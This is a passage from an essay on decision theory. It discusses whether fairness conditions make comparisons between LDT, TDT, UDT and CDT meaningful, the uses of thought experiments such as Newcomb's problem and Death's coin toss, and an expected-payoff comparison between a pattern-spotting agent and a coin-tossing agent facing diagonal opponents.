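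Without unfair problems, the claim still has content, because it covers Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Parfit's stranded man, and a theory can do badly on all three. But it is narrower than it sounds. An LDT agent has a good reason to treat the rock and the robot differently, since giving in to people who build robots encourages them to build more, and natural rocks don't respond to incentives. If treating them differently makes the agent an unfair opponent, a guarantee about fair problems doesn't cover bargaining with such agents, even when they bargain with their own copies.

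Excluding this opponent doesn't remove the difficulty either. A simpler opponent could always ask for whatever the other player's demand leaves, or for $5 if the other player is waiting to do the same. Any player that demands $9 gets it, whether it is a person, a robot or a rock, so the payoff depends only on the act. A player running the opponent's own program still gets $5, while the rock gets $9. That player's defender can say that if the program had demanded $9, the opponent would have too. As in Problem 1, the result depends on whether the other party's choice stays fixed when we imagine the player choosing differently, and the definition of fairness doesn't specify this.

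### What is the test for?

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight questions that someone comparing decision theories might be asking. One is whether programmers who make their agents prefer a particular choice produce agents that do better. Another is whether programmers who accept a particular theory themselves produce agents that do better. Accepting a theory might help a programmer produce better agents even if no good agent should run that theory.

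People use the thought experiments in this dispute to find defects in an agent's reasoning, to rank theories, and to choose what kind of agent to build or become. An opponent's greater computing power is a better excuse for a poor result in some of these uses than in others.

When someone is looking for defects, a loss is excusable if no reasoning the agent had time for would have led to a better result. An agent with no source of randomness loses all ten rounds to the diagonal opponent however it thinks, so its losses reveal no mistake. A traveller who refuses a $1 coin toss that would have given her an even chance of escaping Death can't use Death's computer as an excuse, because seeing the coin's value takes almost no calculation. The UDT agent in ASP can't use this excuse either, because it is faster than the predictor.

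A test can rank rival theories only if the stronger opponent treats them alike. Drnickbone's Problem 2 seems to put TDT below CDT, but CDT loses instead if Omega simulates a CDT agent, so the result can't rank the two theories. Death treats every traveller alike, so its computing power doesn't excuse the travellers who refuse the coin.

A person choosing what to build has no use for the excuse, because a loss costs the same whatever caused it. Suppose one program spots patterns and wins $6 on average over ten rounds against ordinary opponents, but loses $10 to a diagonal opponent. Another tosses a fair coin and breaks even against both. If a fraction h of opponents are diagonal, the pattern-spotter averages

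6(1 − h) − 10h dollars

It is the better choice when h is below 37.5%. The builder can also pay for a faster computer, hide the program's source code, or change the agent's preferences as Schwarz suggests, and none of these requires a different decision theory.
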